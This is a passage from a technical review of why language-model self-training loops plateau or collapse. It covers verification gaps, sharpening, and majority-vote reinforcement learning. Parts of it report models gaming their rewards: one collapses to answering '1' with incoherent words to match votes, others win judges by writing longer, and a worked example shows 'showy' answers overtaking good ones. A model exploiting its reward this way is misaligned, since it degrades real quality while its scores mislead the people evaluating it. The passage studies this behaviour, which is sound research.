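The selector is just as accurate in round three as in round one. It still favours a good answer over a poor one by 7.39 to 1, but there are hardly any poor answers left to reject. (The same arithmetic would amplify anything else the reward happened to favour, such as length.)

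Gains can grow before they shrink. If only 1 percent of the answers started out good, the share would rise to 7, 36, 80 and 97 percent over four rounds, with the largest gain in the third. With two kinds of answer, the variance is greatest when each makes up half the total, so gains grow at first if the model starts well below that point. The baseline run in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* fits this pattern, with gains that grew for three rounds and then dropped, though a single run like this could easily have other causes.

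### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes a fixed reward. This is reasonable when a program checks known answers or when a separate reward model stays the same. But when a model judges its own outputs, the judge changes every round, and when the model's own probability is the reward, the reward changes with the model by definition.

The calculation also assumes unlimited capacity and data, so that the trained model reproduces the selected answers in exact proportion. A real round uses a few thousand prompts and several answers to each. A correct answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries would become more common under the ideal formula, but it will rarely appear among ten samples, so the selector usually cannot choose it.

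Finally, the formula applies to each prompt separately, but a real model transfers some of what it learns from one prompt to others. Researchers rely on this transfer when they train on one set of problems and test on another. It also helps explain how Pang and colleagues' gains on MATH could fade while the model still failed about four in five test problems. The loop runs out of useful comparisons on its training problems, and this can happen long before the model has learned enough to solve the test problems.

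### The cost of mixing in reference data

A developer can slow the process by adding data from outside the loop to every round, as Chen and colleagues did with pairs from an existing preference dataset. Ferbach and colleagues analysed a simple version, in which the model trains each round on λ parts selected answers to one part reference data, which can come from people or from the starting model.

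They proved that the expected value of $e^r$ then stays above its starting level by at least a fixed margin, which is proportional to the variance at the start. If λ is less than 1/(*K* – 1), they also proved a limit on how far the model can move:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\le-\log\left(1-\lambda(K-1)\right)$$

With four candidates, this condition means that selected answers must make up less than a quarter of the training data. If they make up a sixth, λ is 0.2, and no answer can become more than 2.5 times as likely as it is in the reference data, however many rounds the developer runs.

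This stability greatly reduces the improvement. In the example with 28 percent good answers and four candidates, a loop with λ at 0.2 would settle at about 34 percent good, compared with 97 percent after three rounds without reference data. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on two-thirds real pictures and one-third selected ones, and its average reward also rose and then levelled off. Reference data can therefore prevent a loop from going too far, but they also make its gains level off sooner.

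### The generation-verification gap

The formulas so far assume that the selector responds to true quality. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what happens when it does so imperfectly. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of answers from model *f*, such as the share that are correct. A verifier scores the answers, and the scores determine a weight *w* for each one. In the simplest case, accepted answers get a weight of one and rejected answers get zero. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that this weighting brings before any training:

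$$\mathrm{gap}(f)=J(f[w])-J(f)$$

If a model is right 53 percent of the time and its accepted answers are right 57 percent of the time, the gap is four points. Training then tries to make the model produce answers like the weighted ones. If it falls short of their quality by no more than $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$, the gain from the round satisfies

$$J(f_{t+1})-J(f_t)\ge\mathrm{gap}(f_t)-\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$$

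For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between an answer's weight and its quality, divided by the average weight. If both the weight and the quality are $e^r$, this becomes the variance of $e^r$ divided by its mean, which is the gain per round in Ferbach and colleagues' formula with many candidates. The gap closes if quality stops varying. It can also close while the model still produces poor answers, if the verifier gives every answer the same score or if its scores no longer track quality.

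Song and colleagues measured the gap over repeated rounds in four Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have included self-improvement. Each model solved GSM8K problems, then wrote a short justification and a verdict of correct or incorrect for each of its solutions. The accepted solutions became the training data for the next round.

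The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four model sizes. On MATH it took four rounds. The gaps were small from the start. In a single-round test on GSM8K, they were 4.1, 1.8, 3.1 and 3.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model's answers were the most accurate, so it had less room to improve. When Song and colleagues divided each problem's gap by the room left on that problem, the average was 21.8 percent for the largest model and 14.1 percent for the smallest. The largest model was better at finding its remaining mistakes, but its gap did not last noticeably longer. All four models come from one family, so other families might behave differently.

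Song and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model select answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without writing a justification. This method had a larger gap than written verdicts in the single-round test, at 7.2 points, but the gap shrank faster over repeated rounds, falling almost to zero after the first. They found that the method pushed accuracy on individual problems towards 0% or 100%, while written verdicts slightly improved accuracy on most problems.

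In these measurements, the accuracy of the two smaller models rose after the first round by more than the gap could explain. The models had learned to put the final answer in the format that the test required, so the marking program stopped rejecting some answers that were already right. First-round gains in other experiments may include the same one-time improvement, which would make later gains look smaller by comparison.

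### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues suspect that the gap closed partly because the models settled on wrong answers that they also judged to be correct. Over the rounds, the models became less likely to produce even one correct answer in a large number of tries. The same loss occurred when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but not when the researchers checked answers against known correct ones. The main experiment therefore plateaued partly because the verifier could no longer pick out the bad answers that remained, and not only because there were fewer of them to remove.

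A verifier can also get worse during training. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) follows several small models through ten passes over their training data. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at judging solutions fell, and after eight passes it was lower than the model's accuracy at solving the problems. Performance levelled off in these experiments too.

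A fixed verifier can become less useful as the generator improves. Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes and found that a fixed verifier produced a smaller gap for stronger generators, whose mistakes were harder to detect. They compared different models rather than successive rounds of one model, but a model's mistakes also become harder to detect as it improves over several rounds.

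Some tasks have almost no gap from the start. Natural Questions tests factual knowledge, and a model that does not know a fact usually can't recognize it either. The gap was under one point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41 percent of questions correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one, most models could not improve by judging their own work. Qwen-2 72B was an exception. Its accuracy was 8.8 percent, and selecting from its own answers would have added 17 points.

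A model also needs some initial ability at the task. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains Google's Gemma 3 models on logic puzzles about two or three people and tests them on puzzles with up to eight. The model with 1 billion parameters improved from 7.8 to 8.4 percent accuracy, while the one with 4 billion improved by 31 percent relative to its starting accuracy. The paper suggests that a model needs to solve about 30 percent of the puzzles before its judgments help more than their errors hurt. That figure is a rough guess because the paper tests so few model sizes.

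### When problems of middling difficulty run out

A loop can use up its training problems well before it has solved all of them. To form a preference pair for a mathematics problem, it needs at least one correct and one incorrect solution. If each of *K* solutions is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance of getting both kinds is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

With ten solutions to a problem that the model solves half the time, there is almost always a correct and an incorrect one to form a pair. The chance falls to 40 percent for a problem it solves 95 percent of the time, and to about 10 percent for one it solves either 99 percent or 1 percent of the time. Training makes problems of medium difficulty easy but may not make the hardest ones any easier.

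*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* gives this as one of two likely reasons for its plateau. The other is that the labels stop improving. The method labels answers correct or incorrect by majority vote, and for programming problems it also uses votes to predict what a correct program should output. The share of these predictions that matched the output of a known correct program rose from 62.7 percent to 66.8 percent after one round, and then stayed there.

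Supplying new problems is the obvious remedy for a shortage of useful ones. The researchers split about 790,000 mathematics problems into five parts and trained Llama-3.1-8B on a different part in each of five rounds. They trained another model, Mathstral-7B, on the same 300,000 problems in every round and stopped when it no longer improved noticeably. Both models had already gone through one round of preference training with labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The table starts from that point and shows the percentage of MATH problems each model solved.

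| Model | Problems | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | New each round | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | Same each round | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | – | – |

The run with new problems kept improving through round five, which supports the explanation. But its gains were small, and they still shrank at first, from 0.9 points to 0.7 and then 0.4. Each gain is within the error of a 5,000-question test, so the evidence is the steady rise over five rounds.

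The comparison is also flawed because the two runs used different models and different collections of problems, and Mathstral started at a higher level. Training Mathstral on the larger collection had brought no improvement, probably because its developers had already used those problems in training. Some training settings also changed between Llama's rounds. A cleaner test would take one model that had stopped improving, train it further on the old problems and, separately, on new ones, and compare the results.

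Between the first and second rounds of majority-vote training, Mathstral improved more on hard problems than on the MATH test as a whole. The researchers collected 1,580 test questions that it had got wrong before preference training, even with a majority vote over 16 solutions. Its accuracy on these rose from 24.6 percent after the first round to 26.7 percent after the second, a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 0.8 points on the whole test. This suggests that training on solvable problems can still help with harder ones, an effect that the formula for separate prompts does not account for.

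New problems do not need to come with answers, because majority vote supplies the labels, but they do need to be good and unfamiliar. The researchers could not find enough such problems for programming, so they added a new set in each round and kept the old ones.

### When chosen and rejected answers become alike

A self-judging loop rarely runs out of training pairs, because it can nearly always pair the best of several answers with the worst. But the two answers in each pair can become so similar that training on them teaches the model little. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a model from outside the loop, score the chosen and rejected answers in every round of the four-round self-judging run on Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between the scores shrank ninefold over the run, while the trained model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

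The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model's parameters θ, shows why this could matter:

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is β times the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss. The factor with σ always lies between zero and one. The bracket is the change that would make the chosen answer more likely minus the change that would make the rejected answer more likely. If the answers are identical, the two changes cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair.

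Wang and colleagues extend this to answers that are similar but not identical. They argue that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the internal representations of the two answers, so the gradient vanishes as that distance approaches zero. Their proof treats text as continuous, although it is discrete, and the constant can differ from pair to pair. The result is therefore safer to read as a plausible explanation than as a prediction of when training will stop.

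In their data, a weaker contrast did not stop learning altogether. The length-controlled win rate still rose by 2.4 points in round four, when the score difference was smallest. Common training algorithms such as Adam also rescale gradients, so smaller gradients do not necessarily mean smaller steps. The bigger danger may be that the signal shared across pairs becomes weak compared with the noise from individual examples.

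To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues draw the two sides of each pair from different stages of training. The current model and the original model each generate seven answers, and the current model scores them all. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which generates seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces it. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs to complete the round. Because each round trains two models, the researchers compare two rounds of this method with four ordinary rounds.

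After two rounds, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, while ordinary self-judging reached 19.9 percent after four rounds. Another experiment used the original model's answers but no future model, which allows a round-by-round comparison of the runs.

| Source of rejected answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
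| Current model | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Current or original model | 8.7 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |

In round one, the current model is the original model, so the two runs differ only in the number of answers available for rejection. Their scores differed by about one point in that round and by more than seven in round three, which is consistent with older answers helping most once the model has moved away from its starting point. This growing gap is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison of final scores, because only the pool of rejected answers changed. The gain in round four was still just one point, so the remedy delayed the plateau but did not remove it.

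A wide contrast can also train the model toward the wrong traits, because an old model's answers differ from a new model's in style and length as well as quality, and DPO reinforces all of those differences. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with Auto-J 13B, a separate judging model, the second round of the full method raised the raw win rate from 31.3 to 35.4 percent but lowered the length-controlled rate from 26.6 to 19.9 percent. The model probably won more often by writing longer answers. The length-controlled rate also fell slightly in the second round for Mistral-7B, which judged its own answers.

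### Exhaustion or drift

Exhaustion explains why scores stop rising, but not why they would fall. In *TPMM-DPO*, a loop with a separate reward model peaks in the second round and gets worse in the third and last. The paper trains Llama 3.2 3B on requests for help and swaps the chosen and rejected answers in 10 percent of the pairs to imitate errors in the preference data.

When each round used the previous model as its reference, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7 percent after round two to 23.4 percent after round three. The paper's blended reference is a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far. In round three, this reference gave a win rate of 31.6 percent with equal weights and 38.8 percent with weights fitted to the preference data.

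The researchers repeated the runs with different numbers of swapped pairs. The next table shows win rates against the model before preference training, where 50 percent means no improvement.

| Pairs swapped | Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Previous model | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| None | Fitted blend | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | Previous model | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
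| 10% | Fitted blend | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | Previous model | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 30% | Fitted blend | 53.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

These results suggest drift, in which errors from one round carry over into the next, more than exhaustion. Without swapped pairs, the ordinary loop kept improving, though by less each round, and it declined only when the data contained errors. The loop with a blended reference also made large gains in round three from the same prompts and reward model, so there was still plenty to learn. Even without swapped pairs, it gained 4.7 points in that round, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary loop, so exhaustion cannot fully explain the slowdown in the clean run either.

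The paper calls the decline over-optimization, but its figures do not fit the usual meaning of that term. The average score from the reward model that selected the model's answers fell from 0.621 in round two to 0.589 in round three, below its level after round one. If the model had learned to exploit the reward model, that score should have risen while other measures fell.

With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the drop from 61.5 to 59.7 percent could be noise. The 5.3-point fall in the length-controlled rate is less likely to be noise. Changing the reference also changes how strongly the loss constrains the model, so a different value of β might have prevented some of the decline without any blending.

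Exhaustion may also make drift more likely. When good and poor answers are easy to tell apart, nine correct labels can outweigh one wrong label. Once the answers are nearly alike, the correct labels provide less training signal, and the model may start to fit the errors and accidental details of particular pairs. Testing this would require varying the number of wrong labels and the contrast between answers separately, but *TPMM-DPO* varies only the labels.

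## When the model's own confidence does the selecting

When the model's own probability is the reward, the formula for repeated selection has to change, because the reward no longer stays fixed.

Let $\pi_t$ be the model after *t* rounds, and let an answer's reward be $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Each round maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$. The best solution multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as before, which now gives

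$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

When β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Three rounds raise the original probabilities to the eighth power, whereas a reward fixed at $\log\pi_0$ would have raised them only to the fourth. Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them increases the large ones relative to the small ones, so the model concentrates on its most likely answer. Researchers call this sharpening. Sharpening never changes the order of the answers from most to least likely.

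### A worked example

Suppose every question has one right and one wrong answer. On 70 percent of questions, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other 30 percent, that probability is 0.4. The table shows the results of the ideal update with β = 1.

| Round | Accuracy of one sampled answer (%) | Accuracy of the most likely answer (%) | Probability of the most likely answer (%) |
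|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.0 | 70 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 57.7 | 70 | 69.2 |
| 2 | 63.4 | 70 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 68.5 | 70 | 96.2 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 70 | 99.8 |

Accuracy cannot pass 70 percent, because on the remaining questions the starting model already gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. After three rounds, the model gives the wrong answer to those questions 96 percent of the time. Sampling many answers from the starting model and taking the most common one would already have scored 70 percent. Training only lets the model match that score with a single answer per question.

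The last two columns show how confidence changes. At the start, the model's top answer is right more often than its probability would imply. After one round the two figures are almost equal, and later rounds make the model overconfident.

Sharpening can also make accuracy rise and then fall. For example, if the right answer starts with probability 0.8 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half, accuracy goes from 62.5 percent to 67.1, 65.3, 58.4 and 51.9 percent over four rounds. Accuracy on the first half is nearly perfect after one round and has little room to improve, while on the second half the wrong answers, which started out slightly more likely, keep gaining probability.

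These examples treat an answer as a single item, but many different texts can end in the same result. A model might give a probability of 1 percent to each of 60 solutions that reach the right result, and 10 percent to each of four short guesses that reach a wrong one. A majority vote favours the right result by 60 to 40. Squaring the probability of each text cuts the right result's share to 13 percent. Selecting by majority vote and selecting by log-probability can therefore push the same model in opposite directions.

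### The case for sharpening

A model that trains only on its own judgments gains no outside information, but it can get better at using what it has learned. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the fact that a model can quickly calculate the probability of a given text, but may have to search an enormous number of candidates to find the most likely one. If likely texts tend to be good, training can do this search in advance, so the model doesn't have to repeat it for every question.

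To test this, they drew 50 answers to each question from several models and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task. Correct answers also tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination. On every task, at least one model did better this way than with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next word at each step, but some combinations did worse.

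Drawing more candidates sometimes reduced accuracy. This happened when the model was weak at the task, and when the most probable answers were too short to include any reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Choosing by majority vote usually improved accuracy more than choosing by raw probability.

Huang and colleagues then trained models on the most probable of the 50 answers, using four pairs of model and task that had looked promising. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2 percent on MATH, 12.5 percent on ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, and 1.8 percent on GSM8K. Mistral-7B's rose by 8.9 percent on MATH, plus or minus 5.6. These are relative gains, averaged over three seeds, and use the best checkpoint from each run. Training can therefore capture some of the benefit of the search, but each experiment had only one round.

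The theory also gives a minimum number of samples needed for sharpening. In the worst case, this minimum grows in proportion to the average of one over the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that answer appears once in a thousand samples, a loop needs on the order of a thousand samples to find it. Training on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can need fewer samples, though only under further assumptions about the model.

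### What the guarantee for repeated rounds covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this theory to *T* rounds, each with *n* new pairs of answers. Its main theorem limits how often the final model lacks confidence in its own favourite answer, $y_T^*$:

$$\Pr_x\left[1-\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\ge\delta\right]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

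The symbol ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average of one over the probability that the starting model gives its most likely answer, so it is large when the model has low confidence. The quantity *c* is the smallest probability that any model in the series gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

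The theorem requires *c* and γ to be positive. It also assumes that the network can represent the ideal update exactly and that β is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 pairs, that limit is about 0.01. The theorem therefore describes very aggressive updates, since one ideal round at β = 0.01 raises every probability to the power of 101.

The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that repetition overcomes a poor start, and suggests this may explain why gains from self-rewarding training come early and then level off. A companion result shows that, on some hard problems, no method can reliably sharpen a very unsure model in a single round.

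The theorem concerns the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct. In the worked example, the model satisfies the theorem better after every round, even as it becomes almost certain of wrong answers to 30 percent of the questions.

Repetition also helps less than the exponential term suggests. Because *c* is a minimum that includes the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is at most 1/*c*. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the remaining one, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound, ignoring hidden factors. This theorem adds little evidence that many rounds are needed, although the ideal update does make a model more confident every round.

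It is also doubtful that the result explains loops in which the model judges answers in writing. Huang and colleagues call their log-probability reward "stylized" and treat it as a proxy for the model's own assessment of quality, but they do not prove that a prompted judge would behave the same way. They note that a judge's score would fit their general definition of a self-reward, but they did not test one.

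Under the log-probability reward, an unlikely answer can never overtake a likely one, but a prompted judge can score the unlikely answer higher. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize a correct fact before they could produce it, and for a time some recognized facts they could almost never state. A judge could help at that stage if the right answer appeared among the samples.

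Written judgments also have weaknesses. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, so they could not have served as judges to choose between the two.

### Majority vote over a long run

With majority vote as the reward, an ideal update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeating this update leads the model to give only the answer that won the first vote. The proof assumes the winner never changes, which is likely when each vote includes many samples.

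*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested majority vote in reinforcement learning, where each step works like a very small round of self-training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 answers to each of 16 problems, received a reward for each answer that matched the majority answer, and updated its weights. The researchers trained the model separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on recent competition problems.

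At its best, the model's accuracy was about double its starting level on all three training sets, even though the method uses no answer key. On MATH and a set of older competition problems, it did about as well as a model trained with known answers.

On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of what training with known answers eventually reached, then collapsed. The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had learned to produce matching answers without solving the problems. By step 1,200, it responded to every question with a few incoherent words followed by the answer 1.

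At 16 problems per step, the model had seen only about half of DAPO when its accuracy peaked, so repeated prompts, which Chen and colleagues suspected in their own runs, cannot explain this decline. The team also saw a collapse on MATH after more than two passes through the data, and on DAPO with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

He and colleagues later compared majority vote with four rewards based on the model's word probabilities, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Tuning the settings delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

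Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Training deteriorated more slowly with majority vote and with self-certainty, a reward that measures how far the model's word probabilities are from uniform.

To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it had favoured at the start, much as the sharpening formula predicts.

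Training on one problem could still improve the answer to another. The team picked six problems on which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong and trained on each separately. The answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Training toward a wrong answer is therefore not always harmful, since the sharpening can evidently carry over to problems where the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness.

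### Why every problem can end with the same answer

Sharpening each problem separately would leave the model at the accuracy of its first majority vote. It would not make the model answer 1 to every problem, because that would require training on one problem to affect the answers to others, and the formula leaves out this effect.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. In a simplified model with two possible answers, the score that decides the answer to problem *i* is

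$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ is specific to one problem, while *v* affects all of them with strength λ. In a language model, *v* might be a general preference for small whole numbers.

At first, the most likely answer differs between problems, so their effects on *v* cancel out. Then a chance imbalance tilts *v* slightly towards one answer. That answer wins more votes, which tilts *v* further. With three samples per vote, this feedback operates only while the leading answers have probabilities below about 79 percent, because the tilt has less effect on problems where the model is more confident.

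The outcome depends on whether the problems become confident before the tilt takes over. Each $u_i$ receives only 1/*N* of the training signal when there are *N* problems, while *v* collects the signal from all of them. A larger training set therefore gives the tilt more time to grow. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

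In this formula, δ is the size of the first random tilt, *F*(*a*) is the average push that a vote gives each problem at the start, and $F^*$ is the largest such push. In simulations with λ at 0.1 and leading answers at 62 percent, the threshold was about 536 problems. With more problems than that, all of them usually ended with the same answer.

This would explain why He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no drop in accuracy when they trained on 30 competition problems.

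Ding also tested the idea in a small network that compared the sums of two sets of three digits. A design that removed the shared influence never collapsed, and restoring it caused collapse. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real network, although one far smaller than a language model. The formula is less reliable for predicting collapse. One confident network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although the formula predicted essentially no risk.

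*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the sharp drop in accuracy to wrong votes. In its experiments, the share of correct votes kept falling before the drop, and training stabilized when the researchers removed the wrong votes. The two explanations are compatible. Wrong votes reward a universal answer on problems where it is incorrect, and shared parameters spread that answer to other problems. Without the wrong votes, answering 1 to everything would earn a reward only where 1 was correct.

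*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of votes have a shared component. Whether they do may matter more than how many votes are wrong, because unrelated errors can partly cancel while shared ones add up.

### Ways to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy declines. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of DAPO with known answers and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same step. This requires few known answers, but they are outside information that the method was meant to do without. Stopping early also only preserves the gains and doesn't extend them.

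They also took all the votes from the original model before training began. Training stayed stable and reached accuracy similar to the ordinary method's, so updating the votes during training brought little benefit. With fixed labels, the model cannot raise its reward by changing the majority answer.

A third experiment used only the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems and performed about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with known answers. The result was similar whether the team chose the problems by known answers or by how strongly the votes agreed. Ding's theory would predict more stability here, because the model starts more confident on easy problems. But the reward soon settled at around 0.9, so there was also little left to learn from, and the collapse may only have been delayed.

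Other methods change what the vote can reinforce. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks the training signal on the words of the final answer, so training directly changes only the reasoning before it. *JURY-RL* (2026) checks the majority answer with a formal proof system. If the check is inconclusive, the method penalizes the majority answer and rewards the alternatives, so that training doesn't reinforce an unverified consensus.

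Ding tried rewarding the network for giving the two answers equally often across each batch. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the task. Varied answers are therefore not enough to show that a self-training loop is working.

### Training without any selection

Selection is what drives the sharpening in these loops. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution and keeps all of them, the expected update is zero:

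$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\right]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Suppose the model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Training on an A raises A's score by 0.4 units, and training on a B lowers it by 0.6. Since A appears six times in ten and B four, the changes cancel on average. If a majority vote discards the B answers, every remaining update raises A's score.

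The argument rules out a systematic push but not random drift, such as the loss of rare answers in model collapse. It fails if the samples aren't drawn exactly from the model's own distribution, or if the model trains on them again after its weights have changed.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured how much these departures matter. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions and trained on all its answers for five rounds. They tested the starting model and the model from each round on the same 600 multiple-choice questions, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

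Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent, and overall the model was about as good as before at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. But its confidence rose. The starting model was already badly overconfident, so the team first rescaled its scores until confidence roughly matched accuracy, then applied the same correction to the final model. After that correction, the final model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 points. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent.

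Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two common settings: training on each answer twice and using top-p sampling, which leaves out the least likely words at each step. With these settings, the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, fell from 0.293 to 0.117 over four rounds. With exact sampling and a single pass over each answer, it barely changed, going from 0.292 to 0.296. This matches the zero-gradient argument, though the team ran that version with only one seed. Confidence on the multiple-choice test still changed, ending 7.3 points too low, so steady entropy does not guarantee accurate confidence.

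Most of the overconfidence was easy to correct. After each round, the team rescaled the model's scores until its average uncertainty matched that of the corrected starting model. This worked almost as well as a correction fitted to known answers. But rescaling does not change which answer the model scores highest, so it cannot fix a wrong choice.

The researchers also trained the model on only the half of the answers in which it was most confident. Its average confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below for a random half. The theory would predict this, but the confidence-selected run used a single seed. That run was also no more overconfident than the standard loop, which trained on all the answers, so the experiment shows that selecting by confidence increased overconfidence only relative to a random selection of the same size.

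## When the selector rewards something other than quality

Repeated self-training can make a model worse when the selector overrates some answers. Even if those answers are rare at first, each round of selection makes them more common. The selector's score keeps rising, while true quality rises for a few rounds and then falls.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a prompt in three ways. Poor answers have a quality of 0, good answers have a quality of 1, and showy answers, which sound impressive but contain less, have a quality of 0.4. The selector scores poor answers 0, good answers 2 and showy answers 3, so its only mistake is to rank showy answers above good ones. As in the earlier example with many candidates, each round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^r$, where $r$ is its score, and rescales.

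| Round | Poor (%) | Good (%) | Showy (%) | Mean score | True quality | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 97 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 65.3 | 12.7 | 1.69 | 0.70 | 68 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 63.5 | 33.5 | 2.28 | 0.77 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 41.0 | 58.8 | 2.58 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 79.6 | 2.80 | 0.52 | 0 |

Quality peaks in round two and then drifts down towards 0.4, the quality of a showy answer. The ratio of showy to good answers starts at 1 to 14 and grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) each round, so showy answers outnumber good ones by round three.

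The last column gives the share of pairs of different kinds of answers that the selector ranks correctly. This share falls because the mix of answers changes, while the selector stays the same. At the start, nearly all such pairs include a poor answer, and the selector usually ranks those correctly. Two rounds later, most pairs contain a good answer and a showy one, and the selector ranks all of those incorrectly. Checking a selector on first-round answers, as Chen and colleagues did, therefore cannot show how reliable it will be in round three.

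As with the generation-verification gap, the change in average quality over one round is the covariance between quality and an answer's weight, here $e^r$, divided by the average weight. Average quality therefore rises while better answers tend to score higher among those the model currently gives, and falls once that relation reverses. The change in the mean score follows the same formula, with *r* in place of quality. Since $e^r$ increases with *r*, that covariance cannot be negative, so the mean score never falls.

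The rarer the overrated answers are, the later the decline begins. If showy answers started at one in 5,000, they would not overtake good ones until the eighth round. Quality would be 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 after rounds two, three and four, so researchers who stopped there would report a plateau.

### The over-optimization curve

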